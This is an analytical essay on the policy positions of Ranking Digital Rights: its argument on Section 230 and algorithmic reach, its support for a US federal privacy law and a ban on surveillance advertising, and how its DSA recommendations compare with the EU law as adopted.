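# Ranking Digital Rights on platform regulation and algorithmic transparency

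## What Ranking Digital Rights is, and its argument about Section 230

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit initiative that scores large technology and telecom companies on what they publish about their policies on free expression and privacy. Rebecca MacKinnon, a former journalist who had written a book on internet freedom, founded it in 2013. RDR has also used its scoring standards to recommend what lawmakers should require of those companies. In 2020 it joined the US debate over Section 230, the 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for what their users post.

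RDR's ranking, the RDR Index, first came out in November 2015 and covered 16 companies. The 2020 edition covered 26, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Publications*. The researchers break each subject into indicators, or scored standards, and check company documents against them. Hendrix (2022) reported in *Charting the Future of Tech Accountability* that they evaluate more than 300 aspects of each company under the headings of governance, freedom of expression and privacy.

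RDR scores companies on what they publish rather than how they act. A company can still earn points for a published rule it ignores, but earns none for treating its users well if it hasn't put its practices in writing. The method is appealing because outsiders can check a published policy, but a high score is weak evidence that anyone's rights are safer.

RDR spent two years developing its method and drew on several existing standards, including the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, states protect rights, companies respect them, and victims have access to remedy. The principles are not legally binding, but under them companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually finding, preventing, reducing and reporting the harm they may do to people's rights. One tool for this is a human rights impact assessment, a study of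 how a single product, policy or practice affects rights. Facebook might carry one out before launching a new way of ordering its news feed. Due diligence concerns a company's own systems and doesn't require deciding whether the company should be legally liable for a particular user's post. The framework therefore suited RDR, which wanted to hold Facebook to account without exposing it to lawsuits over posts.

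For its first decade RDR worked inside New America, a think tank in Washington. On 1 January 2024 it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that assesses 2,000 companies on their contribution to the UN's development goals (Ranking Digital Rights, 2024). In April 2026 it became independent, with Superbloom Design as its fiscal sponsor. Superbloom provides a legal and financial home, while RDR runs itself. RDR's staff wrote in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* that the arrangement would protect their autonomy. By then RDR had published seven editions of the Index.

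### Section 230 and the attacks on it in 2020

As NYU (2021) summarised it, Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post, and they keep that protection when they moderate the posts. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Facebook. If Facebook deletes the post, the author will usually lose a lawsuit over the deletion. Congress was responding to a 1995 New York court ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That left a service that moderated posts worse off than one that did nothing. The protection does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and in 2018 Congress removed some sex-trafficking claims from it.

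By 2020 both main presidential candidates were attacking Section 230, for nearly opposite reasons. Joe Biden wanted to revoke it and complained that Facebook left falsehoods up. Donald Trump and several Republican senators complained that the companies removed too much conservative speech. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill in 2019 that would have required large platforms to prove they were politically neutral to keep their immunity. The German Marshall Fund's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* reviews proposals from this period. It accepts that the law needs some reform, but warns that platforms may stop moderating altogether if the law makes moderation too risky.

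RDR thought the politicians were focusing on the wrong problem. Its *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models* (2020) described their proposals as pressure on companies to purge objectionable content, which would leave the underlying cause alone. That description fits Biden's complaint but not Hawley's, since Hawley wanted companies to remove less. RDR's case against liability for posts is not much of an answer to him either.

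### The business-model argument

RDR made its case in two reports. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy analyst at RDR, and the journalist Ellery Roberts Biddle wrote *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model*, published on 17 March 2020. The sequel, *Getting to the Source of Infodemics*, by Maréchal, MacKinnon and Jessica Dheere, followed on 27 May. Both reports covered Facebook, Google and Twitter.

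Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) starts its argument with how the three companies make money. They sell advertisers access to particular kinds of people, so they collect a great deal of data on what their users do and infer from it who those users are. RDR calls this surveillance advertising. The companies' software chooses both advertisements and unpaid posts by predicting which ones a user is most likely to engage with, and a user who stays and clicks sees more advertisements. In introducing the reports, RDR said that a message that reaches the people most likely to share it can go on to influence thousands or even millions more. If false or hateful posts provoke more reaction than sober ones, this kind of ranking will give them more reach, even if nobody at the company intends it.

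Maréchal and Biddle distinguish ranking and targeting algorithms, which determine where posts and advertisements go and who sees them, from moderation algorithms, which find and remove material that breaks the company's rules. Politicians who demanded cleaner platforms were in effect asking companies to rely more on moderation algorithms, which Maréchal and Biddle argue cannot understand context or intent. For example, an execution video may be propaganda when one account posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does.

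Scale makes the errors worse. Suppose a platform's users post a billion items a day, one in a thousand breaks the rules, and the moderation software judges 99 per cent of items correctly. It would catch 990,000 of the million bad posts and wrongly flag almost ten million good ones. If the company were liable for whatever it left up, a bad post might bring a lawsuit, while removing a good one would carry little risk because its author can seldom sue. The company's safest course would be to remove anything doubtful. This is why RDR warns that forcing companies to take down more content, faster, would be "disastrous for free speech".

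As an alternative, RDR proposed regulating "reach rather than speech". In its March report, it was cautious about what that meant in law. The public knew very little about how the ranking systems worked, so RDR wanted Congress to compel disclosure first. The public needed that information to have an informed debate about whether and how to regulate the algorithms themselves.

The May report had three requests for Congress, which Ranking Digital Rights' *To stem misinformation online, Congress must address targeted advertising* (2020) set out:

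- Advertising transparency. Congress should pass the Honest Ads Act, a bill to bring disclosure rules for political advertising to the internet, then widen its public database to cover every advertisement and let regulators and researchers audit it.
- A federal privacy law, with an agency to enforce it, that would limit what data companies collect and what they may use it for.
- Corporate governance reform. Companies would have to disclose their revenue from targeted advertising, along with environmental, social and governance information, the non-financial reporting that many investors use. They would also have to carry out due diligence on the social and human rights effects of their advertising and algorithmic systems.

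The governance request is the least familiar of these and the closest to RDR's own work. RDR reasoned that managers who must study their products' effects and publish the findings will have to consider the public interest as well as profit. Investors could then press them. New America's *Getting to the Source of the 2020 Infodemic* (2020), the invitation to the launch, listed institutional investors and Congress among those who could use these levers. But a disclosure duty has the same weakness as the RDR Index. A company can publish a candid assessment and leave the product unchanged unless someone with power over the company acts on it.

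It is also unclear how much a privacy law would slow the spread of bad posts. RDR expected one to weaken ranking as well as advertising, but that depends on which data the law restricts. RDR wanted to ban the use of third-party data to target specific individuals, which would hurt advertisers who track people across sites but have little effect on a feed that learns from what users tap, watch and share inside the app. RDR also asked for purpose limitation, which bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and using it for another. Whether this rule would restrict feed ranking is legally debatable, because the company can argue that it collected the in-app data for that purpose.

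### Posts and paid advertisements

RDR distinguishes between users' posts and paid advertisements. In *We can't govern the internet without governing online advertising*, a 2022 essay, Maréchal argues that states can regulate advertisements in ways that they cannot, and should not, regulate ordinary speech. Most countries already restrict print and broadcast advertising for products such as tobacco. Online platforms have their own advertising rules but enforce them badly. When journalists and activists tried to buy advertisements that plainly broke Meta's rules, Meta often approved them, including some that recommended drinking bleach against COVID-19 and some that advocated genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

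Maréchal's main demand is a ban on surveillance advertising. With or without a ban, she wants companies to report on how they enforce their advertising rules, assess the effects on human rights, open their data to independent researchers and give advertisers a way to appeal. She expects unpaid content to improve too, because for-profit publishers of disinformation would lose income, recommendation systems would have less data to work with, and companies could reuse moderation tools built for advertisements in many languages.

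She then went further than RDR had in 2020, writing that policymakers should consider "whether some degree of intermediary liability for advertising would advance the public interest", while watching for damage to small businesses and media outlets. The essay does not mention Section 230, which is a strange omission because the law covers information that someone else provides, including paid advertisements. Congress would probably have to amend the law to make platforms liable for what advertisers write, and in 2020 RDR had treated amending it as beside the point.

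Maréchal also overstates her legal premise. She wrote that US law does not protect people's rights to pay a company to display or distribute their speech. But in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a paid political advertisement, and held that the payment made no difference. Advertisements for products get weaker protection. The legal distinction between posts and advertisements is therefore fairly sound for miracle cures but rather weak for political advertising, where RDR had wanted Congress to start.

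### The case for narrowing the immunity

Danielle Citron, a law professor who has written for years about online abuse, thinks Congress drafted Section 230 badly. She argues that Congress meant the law's immunity to reward services for moderating responsibly but never made it conditional on their doing so, and that courts then read it broadly. She proposes a duty of care, under which a platform would keep its immunity only if it took reasonable steps against unlawful uses of its service that cause serious harm.

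RDR's warning about over-removal applies less to Citron's duty of care than to repeal. Under a duty of care, a court looks at the company's practices as a whole, so a company need not lose its protection over one missed post, and one that deleted everything doubtful would not obviously be acting reasonably. The duty also closely resembles the due diligence that RDR wants, since both require a company to look for the harm it causes and do something about it. However, Citron's version would be enforced through lawsuits, while the 2020 proposals relied mainly on disclosure and regulators. Nobody would know what counts as reasonable until judges had ruled on it, and a small website cannot afford to be the test case. Many would probably remove too much in the meantime, so RDR's warning still partly applies.

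Olivier Sylvain's *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform* presents a harder challenge because Sylvain accepts most of RDR's diagnosis. He writes that courts have become far more attentive to how advertising-based business models and particular design features facilitate harmful content and conduct. He sees this as a reason to reform the immunity. A person who sues over harm from something the company designed and sells is not really suing over another user's words.

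One of RDR's own examples supports Sylvain. In 2019 Facebook settled a class action by civil rights groups, after the news organisation ProPublica had shown that its system let property advertisers choose which "ethnic affinity groups" would see an advertisement. The advertisement's wording could be innocent, because the discrimination lay in the targeting menu Facebook had built. Maréchal uses the case to show why advertising needs regulation, but a lawsuit produced the settlement. RDR's objection to liability for users' posts does not explain why a company should be immune from liability for its own tools, and RDR could accept Sylvain's reform for those tools without changing its position on posts.

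### Doubts about the harm from ranking

Other critics reject RDR's account of the problem. Reason's *In Defense of Algorithms* holds that a wealth of research contradicts the idea that algorithms are destroying minds and the social fabric, and that at best they make people less likely to encounter extremist content. The strongest evidence for these critics comes from an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta around the 2020 election. For three months, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms, and their political polarisation did not measurably change. They saw more material from untrustworthy sources, the reverse of what RDR's argument predicts, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil material.

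Posts can also spread widely without any ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes three ways a post can spread: to its author's subscribers, through a network of people who pass it on, or by an algorithm's recommendation. Real platforms mix them. Some of the effects that worry people involve no algorithm, so a law on ranking would not address them.

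Some evidence also supports RDR's position. Shen (2025) built a statistical model of users, algorithms and news outlets from Facebook posts and engagement figures. In the model, readers like both agreeable and surprisingly slanted stories, and the platform weights those tastes nearly three times too heavily. Outlets respond by adding slant online solely to win the audience that the platform allocates. Changes to the algorithm could remove roughly 90 per cent of the added slant. These results are simulated, and they concern slanted news, which is milder than hate speech or disinformation. But they point to an effect that the Meta experiment could not have detected, because newspapers keep writing for the algorithm when only a few users switch to a chronological feed.

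RDR's own data cannot show whether ranking makes people see more falsehoods, because the Index and the pilot study behind the 2020 reports record what companies disclose about advertising and algorithms. RDR admitted that the public knew very little about these systems, yet it was confident that changing them could "significantly reduce" disinformation and hateful content. The evidence RDR had supported its request for disclosure, but this prediction went beyond that evidence.

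Even if ranking causes the harm, it may be hard to regulate reach separately from speech. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) treats algorithmic curation as editorial discretion protected by the First Amendment, with Section 230 as a backup protection. R Street's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (2025) warns that too much regulation of curation invites government control over the flow of information. The Supreme Court partly supported this view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), writing that a platform engages in expression when it curates a feed by its own content standards. The Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, which are close to what RDR describes.

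### Where the law and RDR stand in 2026

Section 230 was still in force when it turned 30 in February 2026. Defending the law on its anniversary, Cato Institute (2026) noted many proposals to modify or eliminate it. Some bills would push platforms to moderate more and others would discourage certain kinds of moderation, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose survey includes the Congress that sits until January 2027. A bipartisan group of senators has introduced a bill to sunset the law. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, replied that removing Section 230 "would only devastate freedom of expression" and proposed narrower reforms.

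The courts' reading of Section 230 has changed more than the statute has. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Drawing on *Moody*, the judges reasoned that if a recommendation is the platform's own expression, it is not information from somebody else, so Section 230 does not cover it. In 2025, another appeals court held that the law does protect Facebook's ranking of users' posts. Huddleston (2026), in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*, sees a risk that *Anderson* will create a moderator's dilemma like the one Prodigy faced in 1995, in which a company that sorts posts takes on liability that a company doing nothing avoids.

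*Anderson* separates reach from speech, as RDR urged in 2020, but it does this by exposing companies to lawsuits, which RDR had not asked for. A platform that can be held liable for a recommendation has a reason to stop recommending anything doubtful, so platforms could end up recommending too little instead of removing too much. Doubtful posts would stay up, but few people would find them. This would harm free expression less than deletion, though the difference may be small for someone without followers.

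RDR has continued to emphasize the business model. Maréchal repeated the diagnosis in 2022 and changed position only on advertisements. When RDR announced its independence in 2026, it claimed to have been among the first to see that tech accountability had to address surveillance-based business models. The announcement did not mention Section 230, and RDR used neither text to retract its 2020 argument or to address whether liability for a recommendation is liability for reach or for speech.

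## Support for a US federal privacy law and a ban on surveillance advertising

In 2020, RDR asked Congress for a federal privacy law, among other things. By 2022 it also wanted a ban on surveillance advertising, and that year it approached both Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. RDR was willing to accept much less than a ban from Congress, then asked the FTC for a full ban.

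RDR's support began on 26 January with a comment to the FTC backing a petition from Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, to ban surveillance advertising as an unfair trade practice. A ban by the agency would not have needed a vote in Congress. RDR called the business model "inherently at odds with civil and human rights", as Ranking Digital Rights (2022) recalled in a later submission.

That spring Maréchal repeated the demand in her essay on online advertising. She wanted a shift to approaches such as contextual advertising, where the advertiser chooses a page instead of a person. A shoe company might advertise beside an article on running, and every reader would see the same ad. Maréchal accepted that small businesses and online journalism need advertising. If a ban was not politically feasible, she wanted governments to regulate data collection and targeting, though she warned that more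 complex rules would be harder and costlier to enforce. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had already introduced the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in January, but it never came to a vote.

### The bill RDR endorsed

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) got much further. On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53–2 to send it to the full House. RDR backed the bill that week, after the vote, in *RDR Endorses the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*.

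The bill's central rule was data minimisation. A company could collect, use or pass on personal data only as far as "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide something the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes, such as billing, security or a product recall. RDR wrote that collection for any other purpose "would simply be prohibited". It welcomed this as the end of notice and consent, the usual American practice, in which a company publishes a privacy policy and treats anyone who uses its service as having agreed to it.

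But targeted advertising is the last of the 17 purposes in the text printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). A company could not collect data solely to target advertisements, but it could target them using data it had lawfully collected for another purpose. A social network collects a great deal of data just to run its service, so this is a large exception, and RDR's endorsement doesn't mention it.

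RDR reported that the bill would have barred companies from targeting people using sensitive data such as health information or location. But it left out that the bill also treated as sensitive any record of a person's activity over time across other companies' websites. *Changes to ADPPA in substitute amendment* lists this category among the July additions. Tracking people across sites is a large part of what RDR means by surveillance advertising, and the bill would have stopped companies from using those records to target advertisements even if the people tracked had not objected.

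RDR overstated the bill's protection of children when it wrote that the bill banned targeted advertising to under-17s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the ban applied only when the company knew the person's age. For social networks with at least $3 billion in revenue and 300 million monthly users, the ban also applied if the company should have known. A small app was covered only if it actually knew, which gave it a reason not to ask users their age. Adults got a right to opt out of targeted advertising.

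The civil rights section prohibited most companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, sex or other protected characteristics. RDR thought this would be the first law to extend such protections explicitly online. The rule would cover discriminatory uses of data even when the advertiser doesn't intend to discriminate. Muhammad Ali and colleagues found in 2019 that Facebook's delivery software can send an advertisement to a skewed audience without any instruction from the advertiser, because it is designed to reach the people most likely to respond. As RDR later told the FTC, restricting what advertisers may select cannot fix that.

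The bill's impact assessments were closest to RDR's own standards. They applied to "large data holders", which RDR described as companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data on more than 5 million people. Under the bill, a company also had to hold sensitive data on more than 200,000 people, as any big advertising platform would. The bill's definition of an algorithm included software that ranks, recommends or amplifies information, so the assessments could have covered Facebook's news feed, which RDR had wanted Facebook to study since 2020.

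However, these assessments were rather weak. Each company would assess itself and describe its steps to mitigate harm, but would not have to show that the steps work. It would send the assessment to the FTC, and to Congress on request, but would not have to publish it. RDR's researchers could have learned nothing from an unpublished assessment, yet RDR praised this part of the bill without raising this problem.

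The main objection to the bill was that it would pre-empt, or override, state law. The ADPPA would have displaced the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, while sparing sixteen categories of other state laws and a few specific statutes, including the Illinois law on biometric data. California's attorney general and nine other attorneys general objected that this would set a "ceiling" on privacy rights instead of a floor, and that states needed to be able to respond to new technology. Both committee votes against the bill came from California Democrats, as Pepper reported in *House committee advances bipartisan federal data privacy bill to full chamber*. One was Eshoo, who opposed the bill despite RDR's endorsement of it and had sponsored the ban on surveillance advertising that RDR wanted.

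RDR replied that the ADPPA was stronger than California's laws. Even if that was true in 2022, it didn't address the attorneys general's other concern, that states should keep the power to pass better laws later. RDR would have preferred a bill that ended surveillance advertising, but it would not give up real protections for "an ideal that remains out of reach". It also thought, correctly, that this was probably the last chance for a federal privacy law under President Biden.

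### What RDR asked of the FTC

In August 2022 the FTC issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on commercial surveillance, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a rule. RDR responded on 21 November with a 34-page comment. It no longer had to consider what could pass the House, and it again asked for a ban on surveillance advertising.

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) drew part of its evidence from its own 2022 ranking. No company scored above 47 per cent on RDR's standards for targeted advertising. Of the seven American companies, only Meta disclosed any assessment of the risks its targeted advertising posed to free expression, privacy or non-discrimination. All seven either switched targeted advertising on by default or did not disclose whether they did. RDR concluded from such gaps that the companies probably could not govern their advertising and wanted to hide this. Missing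 disclosures are not enough to support that conclusion. The comment has better evidence from test purchases of prohibited advertisements.

The first of RDR's five recommendations was to treat commercial surveillance as an unfair trade practice. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. RDR wanted a rule that limited data collection and use so strictly that surveillance advertising could not continue. In its comment, RDR listed injuries at length but said little about benefits, where the advertising industry has its best arguments.

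RDR wanted the FTC to move beyond notice and consent. People do not read privacy policies, which are long and confusing, and they often have no real competitor to switch to. Even careful readers cannot foresee how a company, or anyone who buys its data, will use that data years later. RDR would keep consent for legitimate uses, provided people who refuse optional data collection get the same service as everyone else.

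The third recommendation was to set standards for data minimisation and purpose limitation. Purpose limitation requires a company to know which data it uses for what, which may be difficult. RDR cites a leaked Meta document from 2022 in which staff admitted they could not confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

The fourth item was a list of sixteen permissible purposes, which is the ADPPA's list without targeted advertising. RDR also tightened two of the others. Companies could not share data with the police without a court order or the person's explicit consent, and anyone could withdraw consent to a company's marketing of its own products. The ADPPA let companies maintain and improve their products using only data they already held. RDR's list is looser here because it drops that condition, perhaps by accident.

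Finally, RDR wanted companies to disclose what data they collect, infer and share, why they do so, and how long they keep it. It also wanted them to undergo regular independent audits, which would check these disclosures and be submitted to the FTC. This would make up for the biggest weakness of the RDR Index, its reliance on published policies.

RDR, which asks companies to conduct human rights impact assessments, also asked the FTC to carry out or commission one for its own rule, including possible effects on people outside the United States. The request makes sense because the rule could change how American platforms treat users abroad, who have no say in it.

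### One advertisement under three sets of rules

Suppose an adult who lives in a state with no privacy law of its own belongs to a running group on a social network. She has looked at shoes on a shop's website and read about knee pain on a health site, and both sites sent the network a record of her visit. Her phone reports her location. A shoe manufacturer pays the network to find likely buyers.

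| May the network use this to choose the advertisement? | Current federal law | ADPPA | RDR's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her running group on the network | Yes | Yes, unless she opts out | No |
| Her visits to the shop and the health site | Generally yes | No | No |
| Her phone's precise location | Generally yes | No | No |
| The topic of the page she has open | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Current law mostly requires companies to keep the commitments in their terms of service, as Null explains in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* (2026), so a network usually complies if it discloses its tracking in a policy few people read. Under the ADPPA, the visits and the location count as sensitive data, and the network cannot use them for advertising. It can still use her running group, which it knows about from operating its own service, until she opts out.

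Under RDR's proposal, the network could not target her individually, but it could show the shoe advertisement to everyone who opened the running group's page. The shop could still email her about its own products if she had bought from it before and had not withdrawn consent.

For adults, the ADPPA and the ban differ mainly in how they treat data that a platform gathers on its own service. Meta has more of this data than almost any other company, so the ADPPA, a compromise, would have been easier on Meta than on advertising firms with no users of their own. Neither set of rules would clearly stop a social network from using a user's running group to rank her feed.

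Advertising trade groups object that targeting lets small firms find customers affordably and pays for free services. There is good evidence for the first claim. In an experiment with tens of thousands of advertisers on Meta, Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld data collected outside Meta's own services. The typical advertiser's cost of winning a customer rose by more than a third, and smaller advertisers seem to have suffered more. The ADPPA would have cut off much of the same data, so this cost applies to the compromise as well as the ban. The cost might be lower under a law that applied to everyone, because advertisers would probably bid less for each advertisement if they all lost the data at once.

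RDR's exception for first-party marketing makes the problem a little worse. Amazon could keep using its purchase records to promote its own products, while a new shoe company would have no customers to email. Contextual advertising would help the new company and bring in some money for free services, but RDR gave the FTC no estimate of how much. The FTC would have needed that estimate to show that the benefits of targeting do not outweigh the injury.

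### What became of the proposals

The ADPPA never reached a vote in the full House. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, complained of "major enforcement holes". The bill would have let individuals sue, but only starting two years after enactment, and only if they first notified the FTC or their state attorney general. Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, said in September 2022 that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law. The House committee filed its report on 30 December, and the bill died when that Congress ended a few days later.

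Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee, tried again in 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. According to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), the bill would have overridden even some of the stronger state laws, such as the Illinois biometric law that the ADPPA had spared. A redraft in June 2024 removed the civil rights protections, and the House committee cancelled its vote.

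The FTC also never adopted the ban that Accountable Tech and RDR had asked for. Lina Khan, the chair who opened its proceeding on commercial surveillance, left in early 2025 without proposing a rule.

In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which is much weaker than the bill RDR endorsed. It would let people opt out of targeted advertising. Companies would have to limit data collection to what is necessary for the purposes they disclose, so they could collect almost anything by disclosing more purposes. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made this point at a June hearing, Roll Call reported in *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). This approach is close to the notice-and-consent model that RDR wanted to end. Null adds that the bill doesn't require impact assessments or give individuals a right to sue. Zweifel-Keegan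 and Botero write in *SECURE Data Act* that the bill would also override any state law that "relates to" its provisions.

The bill was still in committee at the end of August. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

Meanwhile, the states have done much of what the attorneys general wanted them to be free to do. Five had general privacy laws when the committee voted on the ADPPA, and 22 had them by June 2026. Maryland now forbids the sale of sensitive data, and Californians can use one request to have all data brokers delete their data. But many of the new laws are weak, and more than half the states still have no such law in force. People in those states have been waiting since 2022 for protections the ADPPA would have given them, which is a fairly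 strong argument for the compromise RDR accepted.

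## What RDR asked of the EU Digital Services Act, and what the law requires

Congress has passed none of the laws RDR asked for, but the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, in October 2022. Two years earlier, RDR had sent its recommendations to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, during a public consultation on what the act should contain.

Ranking Digital Rights' *Transparency and Accountability Standards for Online Platforms* is a six-page submission from September 2020. In it, RDR offered twenty indicators from the 2020 RDR Index as ready-made benchmarks, but did not draft legal language or say which companies the law should cover. An indicator can't simply become law, because it gives a company credit for disclosing something, while a law has to specify who must disclose it and what happens if they don't.

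### The twenty indicators

On advertising, RDR wanted companies to study how their targeting affects free expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and to reduce the risks they find (G4c). It asked them to publish their rules on advertising content (F3b) and targeting (F3c), including any audience categories they forbid. It also asked them to report, at least once a year, how many advertisements they removed and which rules the advertisements broke. RDR labelled the last demand F4d, its code in the *Draft Indicators* (2019), but the final *2020 Indicators* put it under F4c. RDR's boldest demand was that people see targeted advertisements only if they explicitly opt in (P7).

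On content moderation, RDR wanted companies to assess how enforcing their rules affects users' rights (G4b), publish those rules and explain how they find violations (F3a), and release data on the posts they remove and the accounts they restrict (F4a and F4b). RDR accepted that platforms should have rules against things like toxic speech, but it did not ask for faster removal, which is consistent with its warnings in the Section 230 debate.

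RDR wanted companies to commit publicly to human rights when developing algorithmic systems (G1), assess the systems' effects (G4d) and write a plain-language policy on their use (F1d). It also wanted companies to explain how they use people's data to develop algorithms and what control people have over that use (P1b and P7).

Indicator F12 covers the software that ranks and recommends posts. Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* says companies should disclose how this software works, how users can control the use of their information, whether it is on by default and whether users can opt in. This is a weaker demand than the one on advertising, because a company could satisfy much of F12 by disclosing that its ranked feed is always on.

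RDR also supported a separate response by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation. *GPD responds to consultation on EU Digital Services Act* (2020) urged the Commission to try non-regulatory measures against legal but harmful content first, and to impose new duties only where there was evidence that a service caused or facilitated harm. The response also called for a "Good Samaritan" clause, so that platforms would not be worse off if they voluntarily looked for illegal content, as Prodigy had been for moderating. New America's Open Technology Institute made its own submission, which is not evidence of RDR's views even though RDR was then part of New America.

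### The demands beside the final law

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives platforms less protection from lawsuits than Section 230 does. A platform is not liable for an illegal post it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. The law includes a Good Samaritan clause and bars governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post.

The act imposes its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission designated the first of them in April 2023, and the act has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. The verdicts below cover the largest platforms because those are the kind RDR ranks.

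| RDR's demand | Final DSA | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks to rights from advertising, moderation and algorithms (G4b, G4c, G4d) | Yearly risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34, 35), with published results (42) | Met, for risks in the EU |
| Have accredited outsiders check the assessments (G4b, G4c, G4d) | Yearly independent audit (37) | Partly met: auditors need no human rights accreditation |
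| Publish clear rules for posts and give notice before changing them (F1a, F2a, F3a) | Clear terms and notice of significant changes (14) | Partly met: the notice need not come first |
| Publish data on removed posts and restricted accounts (F4a, F4b) | Reports every six months (15, 42) | Met |
| Publish rules on advertising content and targeting (F3b, F3c) | Restrictions on content in the terms (14); each advertisement shows who paid and the main targeting criteria (26) | Partly met: no clear duty to list forbidden targeting |
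| Publish the number and type of advertisements removed (F4d) | Public archive that records why the platform removed an advertisement (39) | Partly met: the archive omits the removed advertisement's content and subject |
| Keep targeted advertising off unless the user opts in (P7) | No profiling with sensitive data (26) or of known minors (28) | Not met |
| Explain algorithms, ranking, user controls and defaults (F1d, F12) | Main ranking criteria (27) and one feed without profiling (38) | Partly met: no duty to state the default |
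| Commit to human rights in developing algorithms (G1) | No such duty | Not met |
| Explain and let users control the use of their data to develop algorithms (P1b, P7) | Left to data protection law | Not met |
| No demand in the submission | Data access for approved researchers (40) | Not applicable |

RDR's requests and the law match most closely on moderation data, where the law requires more than RDR asked for. Platforms must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by language, so one whose software works well in German but badly in Maltese should have to disclose that.

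The law also goes further than RDR on publishing assessments. Under Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020), companies need only disclose that they carry out assessments and what the process covers. They need not publish detailed results, because these may include sensitive information. Article 42 requires companies to publish a report on the results, but they may remove confidential material as long as regulators get the full version.

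Under the DSA, auditors must be independent and have expertise in risk management, and they must give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A company that gets any opinion other than "positive" has a month to set out what it will change or justify not following the auditor's recommendations. These rules are stronger than RDR's standard, which only gives companies credit for using outside checkers. But RDR wanted checkers accredited to a human rights standard, while the DSA allows an auditor who knows a lot about risk and little about free expression.

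### Personalisation stays on by default

The submission and the law differ most on opting in. Under RDR's proposal, a new Instagram user would see no targeted advertising until she asked for it. The DSA bars Meta from profiling her using sensitive data, such as her religion or health, and from targeting ads to her by profiling if it is reasonably certain that she is a minor. The act doesn't otherwise stop Meta from showing her shoe ads based on her interest in running.

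Data protection law comes closer to what RDR asked for. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected Meta's main justifications for personalising advertisements without consent. Meta then offered Europeans a choice between accepting personalised advertisements and paying for a subscription. That would probably not satisfy RDR, which told the FTC in 2022 that people who refuse optional data collection should get the same service.

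Article 38 requires platforms to offer at least one feed option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. This is more useful to users than a disclosure under F12 because it gives them an alternative. But platforms may leave profiling on by default, and most people don't change default settings.

Campaigners say that platforms have made the feed without profiling hard to find or keep. GFF (2025), a civil rights organisation in Berlin, complained that Meta does not let people set this feed as their default on Facebook and Instagram. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that YouTube's option is counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. These are accusations by opponents of the companies, but an Amsterdam court accepted a similar one in October 2025 and ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without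 profiling once they had chosen it.

In its guidelines, the EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, tells platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling. If platforms comply, the choice will be fairer, but users who never see it will still be profiled unless they opt out.

### Due diligence and systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 cover free expression, privacy and non-discrimination, as RDR's assessments do, but the method differs. In human rights due diligence, a company starts with the people it may harm, wherever they live, and gives priority to the most severe harm even if few people suffer it. In a systemic risk assessment, a platform considers dangers within the EU to a long list of public interests, including fundamental rights, elections, public health and the fight against illegal content.

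Suppose a platform's hate speech filter keeps deleting posts by Roma activists who quote the abuse they receive. Due diligence would require the company to start with the activists, consult them, fix the filter and remedy the harm. In a systemic risk assessment, the company could list the filter as a measure against illegal content and the deleted posts as a side effect. Article 35 requires "particular consideration" of such effects but does not specify how much weight they should get. The assessment would not have to cover the activists if they lived outside the EU, for example in India.

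Still, the DSA has legal force that the UN Guiding Principles lack. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the assessment up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

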